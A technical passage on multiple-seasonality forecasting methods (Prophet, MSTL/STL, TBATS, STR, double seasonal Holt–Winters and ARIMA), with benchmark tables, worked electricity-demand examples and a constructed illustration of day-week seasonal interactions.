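Prophet leaves a role for the analyst. In the post announcing it, Taylor and Letham (2017) argue that completely automatic techniques can be brittle and are often too inflexible to include useful assumptions. Companies have many employees who know a product well but few who know time series models. When auto.arima() produces a bad forecast, the main settings an analyst can adjust are the maximum orders of differencing, past values and past errors. An analyst who knows that sales jumped because of a product launch can't express that through these settings.

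Prophet's settings correspond to things such an analyst may know: the size of the market, the date of a launch, the holidays that matter in a country, or how flexible the trend should be. The proposed workflow alternates between software and people. The software makes forecasts from several past dates, compares them with simple baselines, and flags the series with problems. An analyst then inspects the plots and adjusts the model. For instance, if every method fails on the same date, that date is probably an outlier and the analyst can remove it. If the errors rise sharply from one forecast date to the next, the series may need a new changepoint.

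The argument is plausible, but in 2017 Taylor and Letham had only anecdotal evidence that such adjustments improve accuracy. The events test provides no evidence for this because it used default settings throughout. Adjustments can also do harm: an analyst who increases $\tau$ until the trend fits the past closely may get a worse forecast. *Forecasting at Scale* says there is probably too little history to choose the prior scales by testing them on past data.

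Many of Prophet's settings are presets because analysts are meant to adjust them. A fixed number of harmonics, for example, is a reasonable starting point if someone checks the plots, but it becomes the final choice when a program forecasts a thousand series overnight and nobody looks at them.

### Maintenance mode

The defaults are unlikely to change now. According to its README, Prophet has been in maintenance mode since version 1.4.0, released on 1 August 2026. The maintainers plan no new features and accept only bug fixes, dependency updates and changes that bring the R package into line with the Python one. An automatic choice of harmonics or a term for recent errors would therefore have to come from another project.

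Prophet still receives maintenance releases, and Facebook's *Prophet* page on PyPI lists version 1.5.0, dated 5 October 2026. The R package is further behind, at version 1.1.7 from January 2026, according to its CRAN page, *prophet* (Duong, Taylor and Letham, 2026). According to the README, the CRAN version is "fairly outdated", and R users should install the latest release directly to get bug fixes and current holiday dates.

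## MSTL: removing the cycles first and forecasting what remains

*Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles* notes that users who give ets() a seasonal period above 24 get a suggestion to try a decomposition instead. Decomposition methods estimate the seasonal cycles and subtract them, leaving a series that a non-seasonal model can forecast. MSTL (multiple seasonal-trend decomposition using loess) does this for several cycles. In *MSTL*, Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2021) built it from STL, a 1990 method that handles only one cycle.

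### STL: smoothing each hour of the day separately

Loess, or local regression, smooths a series one point at a time. It fits a constant or a straight line to the neighbouring points inside a window, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and keeps the fitted value at that point.

STL alternates between estimating the seasonal pattern and the trend, using loess for both. For hourly demand with a period of 24, it splits the series into 24 sub-series, one for each hour of the day, and smooths each across days. It then subtracts this daily pattern and smooths the rest to find the trend. It moves any overall level in the seasonal part to the trend. According to R Documentation's *Seasonal Decomposition of Time Series by Loess*, two rounds usually suffice.

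### Several cycles in turn

MSTL runs STL once for each period while holding the other cycles out of the data. Hyndman's *R/mstl.R* (2024), the source code of the R version, works through these steps:

1. Read the periods that the user has declared, drop any with fewer than two full cycles in the data, and sort the rest from shortest to longest.
2. Fill missing values by interpolation, and apply a Box–Cox transformation if the user has asked for one.
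3. Run STL with the shortest period and subtract the seasonal component it finds.
4. Run STL on the result with the next period, subtract that component too, and continue to the longest.
5. Go through the periods again. Each time, add one component back, re-estimate it from a series that lacks only the other cycles, and subtract the new version.
6. Take the trend from the last STL run. Whatever the trend and the cycles leave over is the remainder.

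With daily and weekly periods, MSTL runs STL four times, once per period in each of two rounds. The second round helps because the first daily estimate still contains some of the difference between weekdays and weekends.

The order matters because a weekly pattern of 168 hourly values can contain the whole daily cycle. If MSTL extracted the weekly pattern first, little would remain for the daily one. When MSTL removes the daily cycle first, the weekly component describes how each hour of the week differs from the same hour of an ordinary day, so Saturday morning can have a different shape from Tuesday morning.

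### How fast a pattern may change

The seasonal window sets how many cycles STL averages. The default is 11 for the shortest period and rises by 4 for each longer one. In hourly data, STL therefore estimates the daily pattern from 11 days, the weekly pattern from 15 weeks and the yearly pattern from 19 years. With three years of data, the yearly pattern is close to a plain average of the three. Setting the window to "periodic" makes a pattern the same in every cycle.

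A short window follows change quickly. At the end of a series, the default daily window uses data that are about three days old on average. In the earlier example of spreading solar panels, the pattern would lag by less than 1 megawatt, compared with 300 megawatts for Prophet's fixed curve. *Multiple Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS (MSTL)*, the statsmodels guide to the Python version, shows the daily pattern of electricity demand in Victoria changing in the same way. It has an afternoon peak in January, probably from air conditioning, and an additional evening peak by May.

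But a short window also picks up one-off events. If a storm raises demand by 600 megawatts at six in the evening on the last day of the data, roughly 90 of those megawatts enter the daily pattern and recur every evening in the forecast. An optional robust mode gives such outliers less weight.

Bandara and colleagues chose the default windows by simulation, tuning them to recover the true components rather than to forecast. They tried many pairs of windows on artificial series with two changing cycles, and 11 and 15 gave the lowest median error in the components. The values from 19 upwards simply continue the formula.

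### From decomposition to forecast

Subtracting the cycles leaves the seasonally adjusted series $A_t$, which is the trend plus the remainder. A non-seasonal model continues it, and each cycle repeats its last estimated values:

$$\hat y_{n+h} = \hat A_{n+h} + \sum_{i} S^{(i)}_{\,n+h-k_i m_i}, \qquad k_i = \lceil h/m_i \rceil.$$

Here $n$ is the last observation, $h$ is the horizon, and $k_i$ is the number of whole cycles needed to step back into the data. Suppose the adjusted series is at 10,000 megawatts and the model forecasts that it will stay there. If the latest daily pattern adds 2,000 megawatts at 6 p.m. and the latest weekly pattern subtracts 900 at that hour on Saturdays, the forecast for Saturday at 6 p.m. is 11,100 megawatts.

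The R help page *Forecasting model using STL with a generative time series model* lists exponential smoothing as the default for the seasonally adjusted series and a non-seasonal auto.arima() as the alternative. Both methods select a model automatically, so the combination, unlike Prophet, responds to the latest observations. OTexts' *Forecasting with decomposition* reports that forecasts from STL and exponential smoothing are usually quite good, and that some companies use them for all their operational forecasting.

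### What is automatic

The R help page *Multiple seasonal decomposition* calls the function "completely automated". That is true in comparison with R's stl(), which makes the user choose a seasonal window. Bandara and colleagues also write that MSTL begins by determining the seasonal patterns in the series, but their algorithm only reads the periods from a label the user has attached to the data. If the label omits the weekly cycle, so does the decomposition. (Some newer methods aim to remove this requirement, including *LGTD* (2026), which its title presents as "season-length-free".)

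MSTL uses the data to settle only one of the forecaster's five choices, how to continue the trend, by fitting a model to the seasonally adjusted series. The user supplies the periods, and the default windows determine how fast the seasonal shapes may change. The level of detail is always the maximum, with one value for every position in a cycle. Where the cycles nest, MSTL captures their interactions without extra terms. It uses no information criterion to check whether a declared cycle is worth including, so it will extract a weekly "pattern" from pure noise.

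Users may still want to make some choices themselves. To forecast the bank's calls, OTexts specifies both seasonal periods, turns on the robust mode, and takes square roots of the data so that no forecast falls below zero.

### Recovering known cycles from simulated data

Bandara and colleagues tested how well MSTL recovers known components. They built series from a trend, two cycles and noise. Each series covered just over three of the longer cycles, with 1,096 observations for daily data and 505 for hourly data. The cycles were sums of five harmonics, either fixed or changing from one cycle to the next. They compared MSTL with TBATS, Prophet and STR, a regression-based decomposition by Dokumentov and Hyndman.

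These are the RMSEs at the middle noise level, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 and each cycle one of about 1:

| Data and component | MSTL | STR | TBATS | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily data, fixed: weekly cycle | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Daily data, fixed: yearly cycle | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Daily data, changing: weekly cycle | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Daily data, changing: yearly cycle | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
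| Hourly data, fixed: daily cycle | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Hourly data, fixed: weekly cycle | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Hourly data, changing: daily cycle | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Hourly data, changing: weekly cycle | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

MSTL was clearly best at one task, tracking a changing weekly cycle in daily data. On hourly data, TBATS was more accurate for both cycles at every noise level, whether or not the cycles changed shape.

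MSTL makes larger errors on the longer cycles because it estimates each position from that position's own history, which here means three values. Averaging three values with noise of 0.4 leaves an error of $0.4/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.23$, almost exactly the error in the table. Fitting harmonics also uses data from neighbouring hours or days, which improves the estimates when the true pattern is smooth, as it was in these simulations.

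Prophet's poor results on hourly data come almost entirely from its default settings. By default it fits four daily harmonics, but the daily cycle in these data has five. The missing harmonic carries a fifth of the variance on average, so the expected error is about $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. For the weekly cycle, Prophet fits only three of the five harmonics, which gives an error of about $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. Raising both settings would have removed most of the error. On daily data, where the defaults allow enough detail, Prophet had the lowest error on the yearly cycle.

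The choice of windows also favoured MSTL. For the fixed cycles, Bandara and colleagues set the windows to "periodic", which a user could do only if they knew that the shapes were fixed. For the changing cycles, they used windows chosen on simulated series of the same kind.

### Victorian electricity and running times

The second test used hourly electricity demand in Victoria from the first 149 days of 2012. The true components of real data are unknown, so Bandara and colleagues decomposed the series with MSTL and treated the result as the truth. They then created 100 new versions of the series by reshuffling blocks of the remainder, and tested how well each method recovered the original trend and cycles.

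| | Trend RMSE | Daily RMSE | Weekly RMSE | Time for 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTL | 208 | 149 | 181 | 7 seconds |
| STR | 399 | 408 | 215 | 612 seconds |
| Prophet | 244 | 371 | 404 | 936 seconds |
| TBATS | 742 | 349 | 383 | 2,521 seconds |

The accuracy figures are weak evidence of which method is better, because the reference answers came from MSTL. If MSTL's daily pattern changes faster than the real one, a method that finds the real pattern scores worse. The running times are more useful. MSTL took 0.07 seconds per series and TBATS about 25, so a firm with a hundred thousand hourly series would need about two hours with MSTL and about a month with TBATS on the same computer.

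Neither test evaluated forecasts. MSTL estimates the seasonal pattern for a day in the middle of the series from the days before and after it, whereas TBATS updates its pattern using only past data. At the end of the series, MSTL has no later days to use either, and its forecasts depend on those final estimates.

### One day of electricity demand in the eastern United States

Nixtla, which makes the StatsForecast library, published the forecasting comparison *Electricity Load Forecast* to demonstrate its own version of MSTL. The comparison uses 32,896 hourly observations from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. It withholds the last 24 and fits the models to the rest. MSTL uses periods of 24 and 168 hours, and an automatic ARIMA model forecasts the non-seasonal part. Prophet and NeuralProphet run with their default models, which for NeuralProphet means no lags.

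| | MASE ($m = 24$) | Mean absolute error (MW) | MAPE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTL | 0.59 | 1,219 | 3.6% | 27 seconds |
| Seasonal naive, same hour a day earlier | 0.89 | 1,858 | 5.6% | – |
| NeuralProphet | 1.06 | 2,203 | 7.1% | 119 seconds |
| Prophet | 1.10 | 2,283 | 7.4% | 25 seconds |

MSTL's error was 47% lower than Prophet's and 45% lower than NeuralProphet's. Both were less accurate than a forecast that repeated the previous day's values. The tutorial describes Prophet as slower than MSTL, but Prophet was slightly faster in the reported timings. Elsewhere, Nixtla advertises MSTL as "68% more accurate and 600% faster" than Prophet and NeuralProphet, well above the gains in these results.

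The test covers a single, unusual day, New Year's Eve 2001, from one in the morning to midnight. Nixtla's decomposition of the full series splits demand at eight that evening into a trend of 33,329 megawatts, a daily effect of +4,254, a weekly effect of +917 and a remainder of −2,108. Demand at that hour was thus about 2,100 megawatts below what the trend and the usual cycles implied. None of the models had any information about holidays.

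Part of Prophet's problem shows in its first forecast, which put demand at one in the morning at 25,294 megawatts, when demand at that hour a day earlier had been 28,326. MSTL forecast 29,159. MSTL's ARIMA model starts from the latest seasonally adjusted values, while Prophet's forecasts do not. But 24 errors from one forecast origin aren't enough to estimate how large MSTL's advantage usually is, and the comparison leaves out TBATS and ARIMA with Fourier terms, which also use recent observations.

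### Where the method runs out

Repeating the last cycle works for forecasting the next day but less well for forecasting the next season. If the data for Victoria end in May and the user specifies only daily and weekly cycles, the forecast for January still has May's evening peak.

Periods must be whole numbers, because STL groups observations that share a position in the cycle. Rounding 365.25 days to 365 shifts the yearly pattern by one day every four years, which is much less serious than rounding 52.18 weeks to 52. Even a whole-number period can mix different times of day. A year of 8,766 hours is 365 days and 6 hours, so the yearly component averages noon in one year with six in the evening the next. Hyndman recommends MSTL for multiple integer periods and STR for other kinds of complex seasonality.

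Each cycle also has to occur several times. The R function drops a yearly cycle from hourly data unless the series is longer than two years, and even two years give only two values for each hour of the year. Other versions are less strict. Nixtla's *Multiple Seasonal Trend (MSTL)* estimates daily and weekly cycles from 186 hours of data on advertisements watched. Of the 168 hours in the week, 150 occur only once in those data, so for most hours no method can separate a weekly effect from chance.

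Calendar effects need separate treatment. Arnerić points out in *Multiple STL decomposition in discovering a multi-seasonality of intraday trading volume* that STL doesn't handle trading-day variation by default. The R function can pass holidays or temperatures to the ARIMA step, but by then the decomposition has absorbed part of their effect into the cycles.

The prediction intervals in R account only for uncertainty in the seasonally adjusted series and treat the seasonal patterns as exactly known. OTexts considers this a reasonable approximation because the patterns are usually much less uncertain than the adjusted series. With the default windows, however, it can make the intervals too narrow for the next few hours. Suppose the noise is independent from hour to hour. Errors in the daily and weekly patterns then add about a fifth to the variance of the forecast error. The smoothing also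 absorbs some of the past noise, which makes the adjusted series look less noisy than it was. Together, these effects make the interval for the next hour roughly a quarter too narrow. The omission usually matters less further ahead, as uncertainty about the level becomes the larger source of error. In the PJM forecasts, the 90% interval widens from ±373 megawatts one hour ahead to ±1,331 at five hours.

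## A constructed example: when weekends have a different daily pattern

If the user declares a weekly period, MSTL lets Saturday have a different daily curve from Tuesday. Prophet's default model instead adds one daily curve to one weekly curve, and so in effect does R's tbats() unless it transforms the data. Four invented numbers are enough to show what this costs. Suppose a small town uses these amounts of electricity, in megawatts:

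| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 100 | 120 |
| Weekend | 60 | 110 |

People get up later at weekends, so morning demand falls by 40 megawatts, but evening demand falls by only 10. This is a seasonal interaction because the size of the weekend effect depends on the time of day.

### The best additive fit

An additive model has an overall level, one weekend effect and one evening effect. It can match all four cells only if demand rises by the same amount from morning to evening on every day. Here it rises by 20 megawatts on weekdays and by 50 at weekends.

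Least squares settles on a compromise. There are five weekdays for every two weekend days, so the fitted rise is

$$\frac{5 \times 20 + 2 \times 50}{7} \approx 28.6.$$

The fit reproduces the average of each row, 110 and 85, and places the morning 14.3 below it and the evening 14.3 above:

| | Actual | Fitted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday morning | 100 | 95.7 | +4.3 |
| Weekday evening | 120 | 124.3 | −4.3 |
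| Weekend morning | 60 | 70.7 | −10.7 |
| Weekend evening | 110 | 99.3 | +10.7 |

The weekend errors are two and a half times as large because weekdays dominate the fit. Fitting the model to a longer history would not reduce any of the errors, because it would only estimate the same compromise more precisely. The errors are also easy to overlook because they cancel out within each day, so a test on daily totals would not detect them.

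### Why a logarithm does not help

On a logarithmic scale, the additive model would fit perfectly if morning demand were always the same fraction of evening demand, but the fraction is 100/120 = 0.83 on weekdays and 60/110 = 0.55 at weekends. Fitting the model to the logarithms and converting back gives 94.1 megawatts for weekday mornings and 127.5 for weekday evenings, and 69.8 and 94.5 at weekends. The weekend evening figure is 15.5 megawatts too low, and the average error over the week is 8.4 megawatts, compared with 6.1 without logarithms.

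A logarithm suits series whose swings shrink as the level falls. In this town the level is lower at weekends but the swing is larger, so the transformation works in the wrong direction. Raising demand to roughly the fifth power would make these four numbers additive, but that power is far outside the usual range of Box–Cox transformations. If the table had more hours, a single power would also rarely suit all of them.

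Some interactions remain after any such transformation. In the British ambulance records, demand after midnight is higher on Sundays than on most other days, yet Sunday's total is the lowest of the week. An increasing function such as a logarithm or a power preserves the order of values, so if a day's curve is above the weekday curve at some hours and below it at others, the function can't make the two curves differ by a constant.

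### The same example in harmonics

In hourly data, the daily harmonic $k$ has a frequency of $7k/168$ waves per hour and the weekly harmonic $j$ has a frequency of $j/168$. An additive model can include both, but an interaction needs their product. The formula given for TBATS extends to any pair:

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\, 7k\,t}{168}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi j t}{168}\right) = \tfrac12\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(7k-j)t}{168}\right) + \tfrac12\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(7k+j)t}{168}\right).$$

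The product is therefore the sum of two waves with frequencies $(7k-j)/168$ and $(7k+j)/168$. Both are harmonics of the weekly cycle, so a weekly curve with enough harmonics can include them.

Prophet's default weekly curve is not detailed enough to include any product of its daily and weekly terms. The curve's highest frequency is $3/168$, while the products' frequencies range from $(7-3)/168 = 4/168$ to $(7 \times 4 + 3)/168 = 31/168$. To include every product, the user has to raise the weekly order from 3 to 31.

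Prophet has 8 daily and 6 weekly coefficients by default, and their products add $8 \times 6 = 48$, for a total of 62. A weekly curve with 31 harmonics has the same number. Its 7th, 14th, 21st and 28th harmonics are the same as the four daily harmonics, so the user should switch off the separate daily cycle. If both stay on, Prophet divides the daily pattern between two identical sets of terms. The forecast hardly changes, but the component plot shows a daily cycle of about half its true size.

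Triebe and colleagues report that NeuralProphet uses six daily and three weekly harmonics by default, so the same calculation gives a weekly order of 45.

### What Prophet's multiplicative mode multiplies

Prophet's multiplicative mode sounds like a solution. The official documentation page *Multiplicative Seasonality* introduces it with a series of airline passenger numbers whose yearly swings grow with the trend. In additive mode, the fitted swings are too large at the start of that series and too small at the end.

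The exact formula is in Facebook's *prophet.stan*, the file that defines the statistical model. For a daily and a weekly cycle it amounts to

$$y(t) = g(t)\,\bigl[1 + s_{\text{day}}(t) + s_{\text{week}}(t)\bigr] + \varepsilon_t.$$

The trend $g(t)$ multiplies the sum of the cycles, but the cycles don't multiply each other. If the town's trend is flat at its weekly average of 102.9 megawatts, the evening effect is +13.9% and the weekend effect is −17.4%. These add up to −3.5%, so the fitted value for a weekend evening is 99.3 megawatts. This matches the additive fit, including its error of 10.7. If the trend later doubles, the error doubles too.

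Multiplying the cycles together would give $102.9 \times 1.139 \times 0.826 \approx 96.8$ megawatts, which is even further from the actual 110.

### An interaction that the data would reveal

Adding one more coefficient, for a variable that marks weekend evenings, lets the model match all four cells of the table. Suppose the town records morning and evening demand for two weeks, giving 28 observations, with random noise of about 10 megawatts. Adding the variable would typically lower the AIC by around 9 points, after the penalty for the extra coefficient.

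An automatic procedure could therefore detect this interaction from very little data by comparing the two models. The usual procedures don't make that comparison because their candidate models don't include such a variable.

The remedies differ a great deal in size. For hourly data, these are the numbers of seasonal coefficients, not counting the overall level:

| Seasonal description | Coefficients |
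|---|---|
| Prophet's default daily and weekly terms | 14 |
| Separate weekday and weekend daily terms, plus the weekly terms | 22 |
| Weekly terms up to the 31st harmonic | 62 |
| One value for every hour of the week | 167 |
| A separate model for each hour, with a level for each day of the week | 167 |

### A full weekly cycle

The crudest remedy is to fit a 168-hour weekly cycle. This captures any interaction between the day and the week, but it estimates each hour of the week separately, so Wednesday's data don't improve the estimates for Tuesday. With noise of 10 megawatts, four weeks of data leave an error of about 5 megawatts in each hourly value. That is no better than the additive model's weekday error of 4.3, but much better than its weekend error of 10.7. After a year, the error falls to about 1.4, and the full weekly cycle is clearly worth using.

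If the user declares a period of 168, MSTL always estimates such a cycle, and auto.arima() can use last week's values to project the interaction forward. The published TBATS procedure comes closest to choosing such a cycle without the user's help, because it can keep adding weekly harmonics as long as the AIC falls. R's tbats() stops at the sixth harmonic, which leaves out 21 of the 24 frequencies produced by multiplying Prophet's default daily and weekly terms.

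A full cycle does not help when the daily pattern changes over the year, as with an evening peak that appears only in winter, because the cycle would have to span every hour of the year, and each hour is observed only once a year. An analyst could instead give Prophet the products of its daily and yearly terms as extra regressors, which requires $8 \times 20 = 160$ coefficients.

### Conditional seasonalities

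Prophet has a cheaper option called a conditional seasonality, a cycle that applies only on some dates. notebook.community's *seasonality, holiday effects, and regressors*, a copy of Prophet's documentation, names a daily pattern that differs between weekends and weekdays as one of its uses. For the town, the user would proceed as follows:

1. Add two true/false columns to the data, one for weekdays and one for weekends.
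2. Switch off the built-in daily cycle.
3. Add two daily cycles and attach one column to each.
4. Fill in the same columns for the dates of the forecast.

Prophet sets a cycle's Fourier terms to zero wherever its condition column is false, so weekday data alone determine the weekday curve. With the default Fourier order, using two daily curves instead of one adds only eight coefficients. However, Prophet has just two days of data a week from which to estimate the weekend curve.

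The documentation demonstrates the method with daily views of the Wikipedia page about Peyton Manning, an American football player. The example fits one weekly cycle for the football season and another for the rest of the year. During the season, views rise strongly on Sundays and Mondays, and in the off-season these increases disappear. A single weekly cycle would average the two patterns, as the additive fit does with the town's mornings and evenings.

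Users have to decide when each condition begins. If the column switches to the weekend at midnight on Friday, the ambulance service's busy Friday evenings will be on the weekday curve. The column can follow any rule, so users can start the weekend at seven on Friday evening instead. They can also mark a public holiday on a Wednesday as a weekend day, which a fixed 168-hour cycle can't do.

According to Packt's *Adding conditional seasonalities*, a conditional seasonality's cycle must be shorter than the period in which it is active, so a yearly cycle that applies for only a few months makes no sense. Even with two daily curves, Prophet's three weekly harmonics blur the drop in average demand between Friday and Saturday unless the user adds a weekend indicator as an external variable.

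In both Prophet and NeuralProphet, the user has to define the conditions. NeuralProphet's *Conditional Seasonality* shows how to do this for the same football data. *Prophet Modelling Interface for 'fable'* (O'Hara-Wild, 2020) lists no condition among the settings for a seasonal term, so users of that R interface would have to build the equivalent columns by hand.

### A separate model for each hour

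An analyst can also split the hourly series into 24 daily ones and forecast each separately. The town's morning model then only has to estimate demand of 100 on weekdays and 60 at weekends, and the evening model 120 on weekdays and 110 at weekends. Each series has a weekly period of 7, which is short enough for both ets() and auto.arima(). Both functions can choose the rest of each model automatically, but the analyst has to make the split.

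The main drawback is that the models don't share information. The most recent observation in the model for six in the evening is from 24 hours before the hour it forecasts. If demand has been unusually high since noon, the model doesn't account for it unless the analyst adds demand in recent hours as external variables. The 24 forecasts also may not form a plausible daily curve.

### Switching and flexible decompositions

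FASSTER ("forecasting with additive switching of seasonality, trend and exogenous regressors"), an R package by Mitchell O'Hara-Wild and Rob Hyndman, switches between seasonal patterns within a model that changes over time. The user must supply a variable, such as weekday or weekend, and the model keeps a separate level and seasonal pattern for each of its values. Only the patterns that apply on a given day contribute to that day's forecast. Unlike Prophet's conditional curves, these patterns can evolve, so the weekday pattern can adjust as solar panels spread. But the weekend pattern still gets new information on only two days a week.

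STR, the regression-based decomposition by Dokumentov and Hyndman, goes further. Hyndman also recommends it for seasonal patterns that depend on outside variables. Its basic equation is

$$y_t = T_t + \sum_i S^{(i)}_t + \sum_p \phi_{p,t}\, z_{p,t} + R_t,$$

where $z_{p,t}$ is an outside variable whose coefficient $\phi_{p,t}$ may change over time. Suppose $z$ marks weekends and its coefficient follows a daily pattern. For the town, the coefficient would be −40 every morning and −10 every evening, which is exactly the interaction.

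Each seasonal component in STR is a surface, with a value for every hour of the day at every point in time. A daily cycle over one year of hourly data has $24 \times 8{,}760 = 210{,}240$ values. The series passes through only 8,760 of them, because each observation involves only the value for its own hour of the day. STR estimates the rest by penalising sharp bends in the surface from one hour to the next, from one date to the next, and across both at once. The penalties enter as extra rows in an ordinary regression, which would otherwise have too many unknowns to solve.

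Weekday and weekend hours can also form two linked loops instead of a single circle, so that Friday night leads smoothly into Saturday morning. Hyndman calls this a complex seasonal topology. STR software can choose the strength of the penalties automatically, but an analyst has to define the loops and choose the outside variables.

### Finding the periods automatically

All these remedies assume that the seasonal periods are known. A few procedures try to find the periods in the data, including the two-stage method proposed in *Forecasting with Multiple Seasonality*.

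The first stage uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites $N$ observations as a sum of waves with periods of $N$, $N/2$, $N/3$ and so on. A wave with coefficients $a$ and $b$ has strength $a^2 + b^2$. The method keeps the $r + 2$ strongest waves as candidates, where $r$ is the number of cycles the user expects. The second stage fits a seasonal ARMA model for each combination of candidates and orders, and selects one using an information criterion. The model includes each cycle as a window of neighbouring lags, so the detected period doesn't have to be exact.

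On a year of hourly load from three companies in the PJM grid, with $r = 2$, the method found windows of 21–27 and 163–171 hours. These contain the daily and weekly periods (24 and 168 hours), which any analyst would have specified. Over five week-long forecasts, the method's average standardised squared error was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for TBATS and 0.85 for Prophet, both of which were given the correct periods. The standard errors were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.47, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

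Detection is more useful when the calendar doesn't set the period. The sunspot cycle, for example, has varied between about 9 and 14 years. For monthly counts since 1749, the method chose a window of 8 to 12 years, while TBATS and Prophet used a fixed period of 11 years. Over the first 100 months, the method's squared error was less than half of Prophet's and about a quarter of TBATS's, but this comparison also used only five forecasts.

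The windows are sometimes hard to interpret. For the Facebook events series, the method selected 116–128, 278–290 and 360–372 days. The last window covers the yearly cycle. The first is centred on 122 days, a third of a year, so it probably reflects the third harmonic of the yearly cycle rather than a separate cycle. None of the windows is near 7 days, although the series has a clear weekly pattern. The long windows contain some multiples of seven, which may be how the method captures that pattern. For carbon monoxide levels in an Italian city, the method chose 18–30 and 37–45 hours. The paper suggests that the second window captures an effect from two days earlier, but that window ends three hours short of 48.

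The user no longer has to list the periods but still has to choose their number, $r$, which the paper calls the most influential setting.

### Why a period does not reveal an interaction

The town's demand and its additive fit both repeat every week and have a strong daily cycle. A program that looks for periods should report 24 and 168 hours for both, even though only the demand has an interaction.

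The interaction does leave a trace in the strengths of the waves. With one morning and one evening value per day, twelve hours apart, the main waves account for these amounts of variance:

| Length of wave | Additive fit | Actual demand |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 204 | 204 |
| 168 hours | 79 | 80 |
| 84 hours | 32 | 35 |
| 33.6 hours | 7 | 19 |
| 28 hours | 4 | 32 |

Nearly all of the difference is in the last two rows. These waves are the fifth and sixth harmonics of the week, at the frequencies $(7-2)/168$ and $(7-1)/168$ that the product formula predicts. The 28-hour wave appears because the daily swing is larger at weekends, not because anything in the town happens every 28 hours, but a list of strong frequencies doesn't show this. With $r = 2$, the two-stage method would take 24, 168, 84 and 28 hours as its candidates, then keep at most two of them.

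How much this matters depends on how the model uses the periods. A model that copies last Saturday's value from 168 hours earlier can forecast 60 megawatts for Saturday morning without any explicit interaction, but it also copies whatever was unusual about that day. If it instead gives half the weight to last Saturday and half to Friday morning, the forecast is 80. Detecting the periods would not improve Prophet's forecast, because Prophet already includes daily and weekly cycles by default and would still add them together.

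## Half-hourly electricity demand: hand-specified models against automatic ones

By 1987, analysts were fitting ARIMA models with both a daily and a weekly cycle to half-hourly electricity demand in England and Wales. Automatic procedures therefore compete with stronger hand-specified models here than in most fields. The forecasts also matter commercially because, as Taylor, de Menezes and McSharry (2006) explain in *A comparison of univariate methods for forecasting electricity demand*, the transmission company's one-hour-ahead forecasts are a key input to the market that balances supply and demand once generators and suppliers have stopped trading with each other.

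### Holt–Winters with two seasons

James Taylor (not the Sean Taylor who co-developed Prophet) introduced double seasonal Holt–Winters in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting Using Double Seasonal Exponential Smoothing* (2003). The method keeps a level $\ell_t$ and a slope $b_t$, as ordinary Holt–Winters does, but has two sets of seasonal indices: $D_t$ for the day, with period $m_1 = 48$, and $W_t$ for the week, with period $m_2 = 336$. The indices multiply the level:

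$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t &= \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{D_{t-m_1}W_{t-m_2}} + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})\\
b_t &= \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}\\
D_t &= \delta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t W_{t-m_2}} + (1-\delta)D_{t-m_1}\\
W_t &= \omega\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t D_{t-m_1}} + (1-\omega)W_{t-m_2}
\end{aligned}$$

Each line removes the other components from the latest observation and moves one component part of the way towards what is left. The forecast $h$ steps ahead, for up to a day, is

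$$\hat y_{t+h} = (\ell_t + h b_t)\,D_{t-m_1+h}\,W_{t-m_2+h} + \varphi^h e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the error of the latest one-step forecast, before any adjustment. Suppose the level is 30,000 megawatts with no slope, the daily index for six in the evening is 1.2, and the weekly index for that time on Saturday is 0.95. The forecast for Saturday at six is 34,200 megawatts, plus whatever remains of the latest error.

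The weekly indices cover all 336 half hours of the week, so Saturday can have its own daily curve. With a level of 100 and daily indices of 1 and 1.2, weekend indices of 0.60 for the morning and 0.92 for the evening would reproduce the invented town's demand, which an additive model could not reproduce.

The method sets the starting values of its 384 seasonal indices by averaging early observations, whereas ets() would estimate them by maximum likelihood. *Short-term electricity demand forecasting* (van de Ruitenbeek, 2017), a bachelor's thesis that repeats Taylor's study, describes the procedure. The starting daily indices are ratios of the first week's observations to a moving average 48 half hours long, averaged for each time of day. The weekly indices come from similar ratios, divided by the daily index so that the two sets don't count the same effect twice. The program then sets the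 five remaining parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\delta$, $\omega$ and $\varphi$, together to minimise the squared one-step errors.

Taylor and his colleagues later obtained these values from 20 weeks of data for each of two places:

| | Level $\alpha$ | Slope $\beta$ | Daily $\delta$ | Weekly $\omega$ | Latest error $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro, hourly | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
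| England and Wales, half-hourly | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

The daily pattern adapts much faster in England and Wales than in Rio. The last two days carry more than half the weight in each daily index for England and Wales, but only about a sixth for Rio.

A user of the R version, dshw(), has few choices to make. *Double-Seasonal Holt-Winters Forecasting*, the function's source code, takes the two periods as inputs and requires the longer to be a whole multiple of the shorter. The correction for the latest error is optional, according to R Documentation's *dshw*. The method doesn't test whether the second cycle is worth including, and it has no term for a yearly cycle.

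### The ARIMA model that an analyst had to build

Taylor's rival was the double seasonal ARIMA model, which extends the seasonal ARIMA equation by one more set of polynomials:

$$\phi(B)\,\Phi(B^{m_1})\,\Omega(B^{m_2})\,(y_t - c) = \theta(B)\,\Theta(B^{m_1})\,\Psi(B^{m_2})\,\varepsilon_t.$$

The full version also allows differences at lags 1, $m_1$ and $m_2$. To see what the extra polynomials do, keep only the first daily and the first weekly lag on the left and set both coefficients to 1. Without the error terms, the forecast becomes

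$$\hat y_t = y_{t-48} + (y_{t-336} - y_{t-384}).$$

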